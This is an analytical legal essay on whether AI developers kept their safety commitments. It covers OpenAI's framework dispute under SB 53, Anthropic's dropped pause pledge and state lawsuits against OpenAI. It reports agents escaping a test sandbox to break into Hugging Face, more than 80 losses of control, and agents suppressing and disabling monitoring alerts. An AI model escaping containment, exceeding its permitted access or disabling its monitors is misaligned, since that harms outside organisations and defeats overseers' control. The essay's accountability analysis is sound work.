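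At that level, the Preparedness Framework required several protections. The dispute is about the one for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model by OpenAI's own staff. For such use, OpenAI had to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These protect against a model that acts against its developer's intentions, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

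In its system card, OpenAI came close to admitting that it did not have them. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but it reviewed the activity afterwards, so it could not stop harm as it happened. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were required only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough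 for something like a cyberattack.

OpenAI had already given this explanation in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

### Testing the two readings

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. A table in the framework lists each threshold with its associated risk in one column and "risk-specific safeguard guidelines" in another. The risk column for High cyber capability describes a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the safeguards are there to address that risk, it makes little sense to require them for a model that cannot pose it. OpenAI could also point out that the framework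 calls these safeguards "guidelines".

The Midas Project's reading still seems better, for several reasons:

- The safeguard column does not mention autonomy, although it does contain other conditions, such as "for external deployment". OpenAI evidently knew how to limit a requirement when it wanted to.
- The framework separately requires a report on misalignment safeguards in its entry on long-range autonomy, if a model has High capability in any tracked category. That entry already covers the combination OpenAI describes, so on OpenAI's reading the cyber requirement would add very little.
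- In an appendix, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomy as one way to show that the risk from misalignment is low enough. This suggests that the company has to establish the lack of autonomy as part of meeting the requirement, although it describes the appendix as illustrative.

An outside reader had also understood the text in much the same way before the dispute over this model. In April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber capability, without mentioning autonomy. The commentary hedged with "probably", which gives a little support to OpenAI's claim that the text is ambiguous. One careful reader is limited evidence, but New York needed more evidence of this kind when ExxonMobil insisted that it had two separate carbon measures.

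The enforcer should also test whether OpenAI complied with the framework as OpenAI itself reads it. The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, but a spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

Some outside testing supported OpenAI. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. In other tests, it often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project also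 argued that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI activated safeguards for cyber capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it did not activate them for autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous enough. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. The framework does not clearly require that caution, but OpenAI would struggle to explain why weak tests justified different conclusions about the two capabilities.

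### Enforcement after the dispute

A case under SB 53 would have faced other problems. The attorney general would have needed usage records to show that OpenAI's internal deployment was "large-scale". It is also unclear which document was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February, since the company did not publish the one it now designates until May. And a court might hesitate to penalize a company for choosing the weaker of two readings if the wording was ambiguous.

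Ambiguity is a weaker defense to a deception claim, because a company can be liable if any reasonable reading of its statement is false. But OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in a note on the day it released the model. An enforcer would answer that OpenAI put the note deep in the system card but wrote in the introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only the introduction would probably assume that OpenAI had activated all of them.

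The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. This reply is not evidence for or against OpenAI's compliance.

The argument about autonomy resumed after the Hugging Face incident. The models involved reportedly operated independently for days, and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked Nolan, "where are the safeguards now?" OpenAI would find it harder to deny that these models had long-range autonomy. But they were later models than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident shows little about what that model could do in February.

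Johnston and other critics also thought the models had reached the Critical level. Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because one way to reach that level is to find previously unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels", and the ones in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review.

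In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI repeats the phrase "of all severity levels", but it promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" and omits the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards. If the same dispute arose today, the attorney general might therefore find it harder to bring a case under SB 53 than in February.

### When an announced change ends a duty

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before suitable safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment, according to Gallagher. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

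This change probably did not break SB 53, because Anthropic had designated a separate compliance framework as the one it must follow under that law. Gallagher describes that framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. She works for a critic of the company, so an enforcer should check her description against the framework itself. If she is right, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to keep most of its more demanding promises, even before the company changed any of them.

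Under deception law, an announced change normally ends a promise from that date. The promise to pause also applied only if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Gallagher does not allege that this happened before February, and if it did not, Anthropic never had to pause and did not break the old policy.

A company can avoid a pause under its safety framework by deciding that its model is not yet dangerous enough to require one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. An investigator who wanted to check would examine the test results and internal disagreements behind those decisions.

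Suppose a different developer decides on January 10 to drop its promise to pause, and announces the change on February 24. It could still mislead people in several ways:

- In late January, its sales staff send customers the old policy as a reason to trust the company. The developer is now advertising an intention it no longer has.
- On February 1, a model crosses the threshold and the developer continues training it. The later announcement does not excuse this, because the old promise was still public.
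- In its announcement, the developer calls the new policy stronger and does not mention the pause. Readers could easily assume that the promise remains.
- In April, the old promise is still on a product page, much as Google's outdated advice to Safari users stayed online.

If none of these happens, even a disappointing change has probably ended the developer's duty. The date the developer decided on the change matters at least as much as the date it published the change, so the enforcer needs drafts, minutes and messages from January.

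To prove that the original promise was never sincere, as critics may argue, an enforcer would need internal evidence from the time it was made. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They were right about the pause commitment, but this does not prove that Anthropic intended from the beginning to drop it.

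A clarification can be harder to judge than an open revision, because the company claims the meaning never changed. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI's note about autonomy would look like an attempt to weaken the requirement. A note in a system card would probably not satisfy SB 53's rules on material changes. Drafts of the framework from early 2025 might show whether OpenAI had always intended the narrower meaning. If they did show this, the attorney general would have to persuade the court that the published words mattered more than the company's intention.

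### Two studies that score developers

Researchers without access to developers' internal records have tried to measure whether developers keep their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises that began in July 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

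The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%, while Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. On protecting model weights, eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average for that commitment cannot be more than 20.8%. The paper gives that average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, so the second figure must be too high.

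A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. Apple also joined a year after the first group, so it had less time to publish anything.

A point does not prove compliance either, because Wang and colleagues credited companies for relevant steps even if other conduct seemed to contradict them. They gave Meta its point for protecting children because it partnered with two child protection organizations, though they noted that its encryption prevents the detection of some abuse. In New Mexico's child safety case against Meta, a jury that saw internal documents later found that the company had made misleading statements.

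Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what companies promise rather than what they do. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices in all 12 frameworks would score 54%.

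The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The researchers noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible change from one that backs away from a commitment unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

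These are useful criticisms of the frameworks, but a low score is not evidence that a company broke its framework. The companies never promised to meet the researchers' criteria, just as SolarWinds had never told customers that it met the 325 controls in its internal review. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company's documented commitments may not match its practice, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53.

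The scores may be a poor guide to which company is easiest to sue. A developer could score 8% with a vague framework and fully comply with it. A detailed framework could score much higher, but it contains more promises that an enforcer can test, and the developer could still break one of them.

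## The state lawsuits over OpenAI's safety claims

By the end of November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI over its public statements about safety. Florida sued in June, eight other states in October, and California on November 16. None has yet had to prove its allegations. California's case most resembles a dispute over a safety framework, because it concerns how OpenAI tests models before release. The other states mostly object to what ChatGPT does to its users.

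| | California | Florida | Eight other states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements challenged | OpenAI monitors its models closely and tests them in secure environments | ChatGPT is safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers | ChatGPT is safe and suitable for young people |
| Practice alleged | AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' systems | ChatGPT gives false and dangerous answers, and little stops children from using it | ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages self-harm |
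| Legal claims | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Ten counts, including deception, negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance | State consumer protection statutes; public nuisance |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $10,000 per willful violation | Depends on the state |

### What California alleges

California's case centers on the July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

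The state alleges that OpenAI described its testing quite differently to the public. OpenAI allegedly said that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw these experiments, and that its sandboxes could keep models from breaking out and causing damage.

These are the state's paraphrases, and OpenAI's exact words could decide the issue. One escape would disprove a statement like "our models can't get out", but not one like "we test models in isolated environments", because the isolated environment may have existed even though it failed. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed only to restricting outgoing connections "by default", so the attorney general, Rob Bonta, will want a stronger statement from elsewhere.

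The alleged claim of constant oversight is probably easier to test. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The state may not need to prove which, because neither fits well with constant oversight. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that after the attack, OpenAI acknowledged it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This admission is even more useful because it describes OpenAI's normal practice, which the company can't easily dismiss as a lapse.

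The state also objects that, during testing, OpenAI removes safeguards that it builds into released models. This is weaker evidence, because a developer can't find out how much a model could help a hacker if the model refuses to try. But without those safeguards, OpenAI depends much more on containment and monitoring, so a false claim about either becomes more serious.

Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it "unprecedented". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also thought it was the first of its kind, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The attack could have been both unprecedented and foreseeable, since OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

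International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. This allegation may matter more. If OpenAI knew about the access in June, the July attack should not have surprised it. If it found out only when it later reviewed its records, the June incident suggests that it monitored its models poorly, but not that it ignored a warning.

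### More than 80 losses of control

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. A court would probably let the state use the admission as evidence because it came from the company.

The number's value as evidence depends on what OpenAI counted. Bonta has described the attack as one of "80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A single unauthorized web request by an agent might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. The number of tests OpenAI ran also matters, because 80 failures in a thousand tests would contradict a claim of strict control much more clearly than 80 in ten million.

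The difference between OpenAI's private and public numbers could support another argument. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. If OpenAI then kept quiet about incidents that met its own criteria, the state could argue that it broke this promise. OpenAI might reply that it was still investigating them, so the state would need to know when OpenAI discovered each incident and how the company classified it.

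### The claim of obstruction

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). International Business Times UK reports a subpoena in October, and the state refers to more than one subpoena. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

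Obstruction helps explain why the state sued so soon, though it is not a separate legal claim in the case. It also helps explain why the state makes its allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it believes them but may lack direct knowledge. Now that the state has sued, it can demand documents and testimony under a court's supervision.

OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will keep sharing information. Two months is not very long to answer a broad demand, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for some redactions, such as protecting the organizations its agents broke into. A judge would need to see the subpoenas, OpenAI's objections and a list of what it withheld. OpenAI will struggle to call this a dispute about scope if it refused even to say what the 80 incidents were.

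### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's claim under the UCL covers OpenAI's statements and its agents' intrusions. The statements fit the "fraudulent" branch, so the state must show they were likely to deceive the public. The intrusions could fit the "unfair" branch, or the "unlawful" branch if OpenAI broke a law against unauthorized access to computers. Such laws often require that someone knowingly gained access, and it is unclear whose knowledge would count when no human directed the agents.

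Hugging Face suffered the attack, but the state does not seem to argue that OpenAI's assurances misled Hugging Face. The state therefore needs to show that the assurances mattered to someone else. Many ChatGPT subscribers may not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models. Business customers would be better witnesses, particularly any that asked about OpenAI's controls before giving its agents access to their systems.

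The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on any statement by OpenAI. In California, a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that unsafe testing puts so many people and organizations at risk that the testing's social value cannot justify the risk.

This may be harder to prove than New Mexico's nuisance claim against Meta, where the judge heard evidence that social media had already harmed many teenagers. OpenAI's agents have allegedly broken into a limited number of systems, and much of the harm California describes is the risk of a worse attack, such as one on a hospital or a power grid. Bonta can reasonably answer that the state should not have to wait for such an attack. OpenAI can answer that testing for dangerous abilities protects the public, because without it companies would release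 models without knowing what they can do. But the state objects to poor containment, not to testing, so the useful comparison is between what OpenAI gained by testing this way and the burden of better containment.

Bringing both claims also means that one could survive if the other fails. The nuisance claim could continue if a judge finds OpenAI's assurances too vague to support a deception claim, and the deception claim could still succeed if the judge finds the risk of future attacks too speculative. The FTC similarly acted against Microsoft Passport without alleging a breach.

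The state wants injunctions, restitution, disgorgement of profits and civil penalties against two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the maximum penalty would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If it instead counted each of 100,000 Californians who read a false assurance, the maximum would be $500 million. The injunction may matter more to both sides than the penalties, but the state will have to say precisely what OpenAI must do. An order to test models "safely" could fail for vagueness, as the FTC's order against LabMD did.

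### A case that does not seem to rely on SB 53

On the first page of its complaint, the state cites only the UCL and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. The introduction does not mention SB 53 or OpenAI's published safety frameworks, and neither do press accounts of the later allegations. The detailed allegations could still draw on both, because the UCL's "unlawful" branch lets the state use violations of other statutes, and a published framework is an obvious place to look for public assurances. But the state does not appear to be suing directly under SB 53, since it asks for $2,500 per violation rather than the $1 million SB 53 allows.

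By not relying on SB 53, the state avoids having to prove that OpenAI's framework required a particular kind of sandbox, or to persuade a judge that a phrase such as "by default" meant more than OpenAI says it did. It also avoids the law's good-faith exception and any argument that OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes fell outside the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

The state also gives up a lot by not suing under SB 53. To prove a failure to comply with that law, it would not have to show that OpenAI's claims had misled anyone or mattered to anyone. The maximum penalty per violation would also be 400 times higher. And every large developer would have learned from a ruling on OpenAI's framework how strictly courts will read these documents.

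Bonta may have judged the framework too vague to rely on, or decided that he needed more evidence first. If OpenAI's records show a clear breach of its framework, he could ask the court to let him add an SB 53 claim. He might also be able to base a claim on the memorandum he signed with OpenAI in 2025, since it also contained safety and security commitments.

### Internal policies and public promises

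The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This differs from alleging that OpenAI broke a public promise, because an internal policy cannot mislead people who have never seen it.

Suppose a developer tells the public that it monitors its tests, and an internal rule requires an engineer to watch every test that runs overnight. If the engineer goes home early one night but automated monitoring continues, the developer has broken its internal rule, but its public statement may still be true. If the rule instead required monitoring only during office hours, staff could follow it and still leave overnight tests unmonitored, which would make the public statement misleading.

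Breaking an internal policy becomes evidence of deception if the developer publicly said that it followed the policy. The policy can also show that the developer knew what adequate monitoring required, which supports the nuisance claim. But a judge should be careful with this evidence, because some companies will write weaker rules if they expect to lose lawsuits over rules that were stricter than the law.

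The state needs more support for its broader accusation about OpenAI's culture. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety". A company can have those priorities without breaking the law, so the state needs evidence of particular decisions, such as a manager's approval of a test after a colleague warned that the sandbox was insecure.

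### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that since July the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. It published a technical report and an independent one it had commissioned, notified the affected organizations, and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised more isolated test environments and more money for stopping misbehaving agents quickly.

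Pusateri also objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on instructions to restrain them.

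This helps OpenAI most against the nuisance claim, where it can argue that its precautions were normal for a new and difficult problem. It helps much less against the deception claim, because if no developer could reliably contain its models, OpenAI had even more reason not to tell people it could. Suing one company first also doesn't mean that the state will ignore the others. Bonta had said he was watching whether the wider industry complied with consumer protection and security laws, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

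OpenAI's own disclosures help and hurt both sides, and California has relied on them heavily. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If OpenAI knew either of these things while it was promising robust monitoring, the disclosures are very damaging to its defense.

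But the same disclosures make it harder to argue that OpenAI was still misleading people in the autumn. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, and people who followed the news after that were unlikely to assume that its sandboxes were secure. The state's deception claim is therefore probably strongest for the period before that date. OpenAI can also cite its new safeguards to argue against an injunction, as Ethicon did successfully after it corrected its instructions. California's rules of evidence generally prevent the state from using later safety improvements to prove that OpenAI was at fault earlier, though they are less likely to exclude a report's findings about what went wrong.

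As with Meta's internal research, a developer that had investigated and published less would have given the state less evidence. A court could reduce the incentive to investigate and publish less by treating prompt and complete disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty. The two sides dispute whether OpenAI's disclosure was complete.

California still has to prove:

- what OpenAI said about monitoring and containment, when it said it, and what readers took it to mean;
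- that OpenAI's practice fell short while it was still making those statements;
- what happened in the 80 losses of control, and how serious they were;
- that the alleged unsafe testing substantially and unreasonably interfered with the public's rights;
- how many violations OpenAI committed and what money, if any, it gained from them.

### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida's suit is broader than California's and much closer to an ordinary consumer product case. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists its ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance.

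Florida's complaint cites very different kinds of statements. OpenAI says that safety is "core to our mission", which is close to puffery. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which few people would take literally. But OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent clearly outperformed humans on realistic data science tasks is specific enough to check. OpenAI also advertised ChatGPT for running a 2,000-acre farm, fixing cars and managing health care, and the state says those advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

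OpenAI's statements to parents are probably the most useful. Florida cites a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default. The state can test this claim against the product's settings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, Florida alleges that the free version has no age check and that parental controls work only if users choose to link their accounts. OpenAI could reply that other protections apply automatically, so the state would need to show which protections a typical teenager gets.

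Florida's other evidence varies in quality. The state cites a study that found errors in about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events. The study measured an error rate, but it covered several companies' chatbots and is weak evidence about advice on farming. The state also quotes bizarre replies from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, including one about the "deep state" and school shootings. These replies are alarming, but a few examples don't show how often ChatGPT gives such answers.

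The allegation most closely related to a safety framework is that OpenAI compressed its safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google. To prove that the short evaluation broke a promise, Florida would need both a statement from OpenAI about how thoroughly it tests models and records of what staff skipped.

Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release. Such direct involvement would matter more than his title, and his own public claims would be easy to attribute to him. Much of the evidence against him comes from the May trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, including diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and testimony about a "toxic culture of lying". This evidence may damage Altman's credibility, but it does not prove that he misled a Floridian about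 ChatGPT. He has also reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him.

The fraud count is probably the hardest to prove, because it normally requires knowledge and reliance. The product liability counts do not require a false statement, but they raise the question of whether ChatGPT is a product. In private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argues there that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

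Florida still has to prove:

- which of OpenAI's claims were factual, and that they were likely to mislead reasonable users or parents;
- how often ChatGPT failed in the ways the state describes;
- that OpenAI acted willfully, if the state wants the $10,000 penalties;
- that the alleged defects caused particular harms;
- what Altman himself did or approved.

### Florida's request to stop new models

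On September 28, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It also wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting its safety, or prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

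The state relies partly on the Hugging Face attack and on recent comments by Altman and others that countries need to work together on AI safety. It argues that AI companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever, but a company can support regulation without admitting that it deceived anyone.

An order to stop developing models in California would also go far beyond the alleged violation. If OpenAI misled Florida parents about ChatGPT, an order to correct its advertising would address the problem directly. Florida's negligence and nuisance claims give it a somewhat better basis for stopping development, but the state would still have to connect future models to harm in Florida.

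OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. The pause makes the request less urgent, though OpenAI could resume training whenever it chose.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable, which can lead it to reinforce dangerous beliefs.

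According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. They cite wrongful-death suits brought by families, and cybersecurity incidents. The suits can show that OpenAI had notice of a problem from the date it learned of them, but they contain allegations rather than findings. The cybersecurity incidents have little to do with whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager.

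Pusateri replied that "no system is perfect" and that OpenAI had introduced protections for young users and would keep improving them. Meta made a similar argument to the New Mexico jury and lost. The states have a weaker case if OpenAI told parents beforehand that the protections sometimes fail than if it told them only that ChatGPT was safe.

Among other remedies, the states want civil penalties, changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, and the profits OpenAI made from people who were harmed. They also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. As with Florida's request, there is no agreed test that would show whether OpenAI had complied.

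Each state still has to prove what OpenAI told its residents, how ChatGPT's usual behavior differed from that, and anything its own statute requires about knowledge and harm. The nuisance claims also require each state to separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes of a user's illness or violence. Because the suits are separate, OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another over the same advertisements.

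### Motions and rulings so far

The main known procedural fight has been in Florida. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that the count about collecting young children's data depended on a federal privacy law. Florida called the move "preposterous" and asked the federal judge, Aileen Cannon, to send the case back. She had not ruled after seven weeks, according to Tom's Hardware. The state then filed its September injunction request in the Highlands County court where it first sued, so the case seems to have returned there.

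FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that a judge had not yet decided on the injunction. Press coverage up to late November reports no decision since, and no ruling in any of the ten states on whether OpenAI broke the law. California's case was then only two weeks old.

The private suits over the Florida State University shooting may produce a ruling sooner. The plaintiffs revised their claims, and OpenAI has again asked a federal court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling there could affect Florida's product liability counts, but probably not its deception counts.

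More states may sue. A coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
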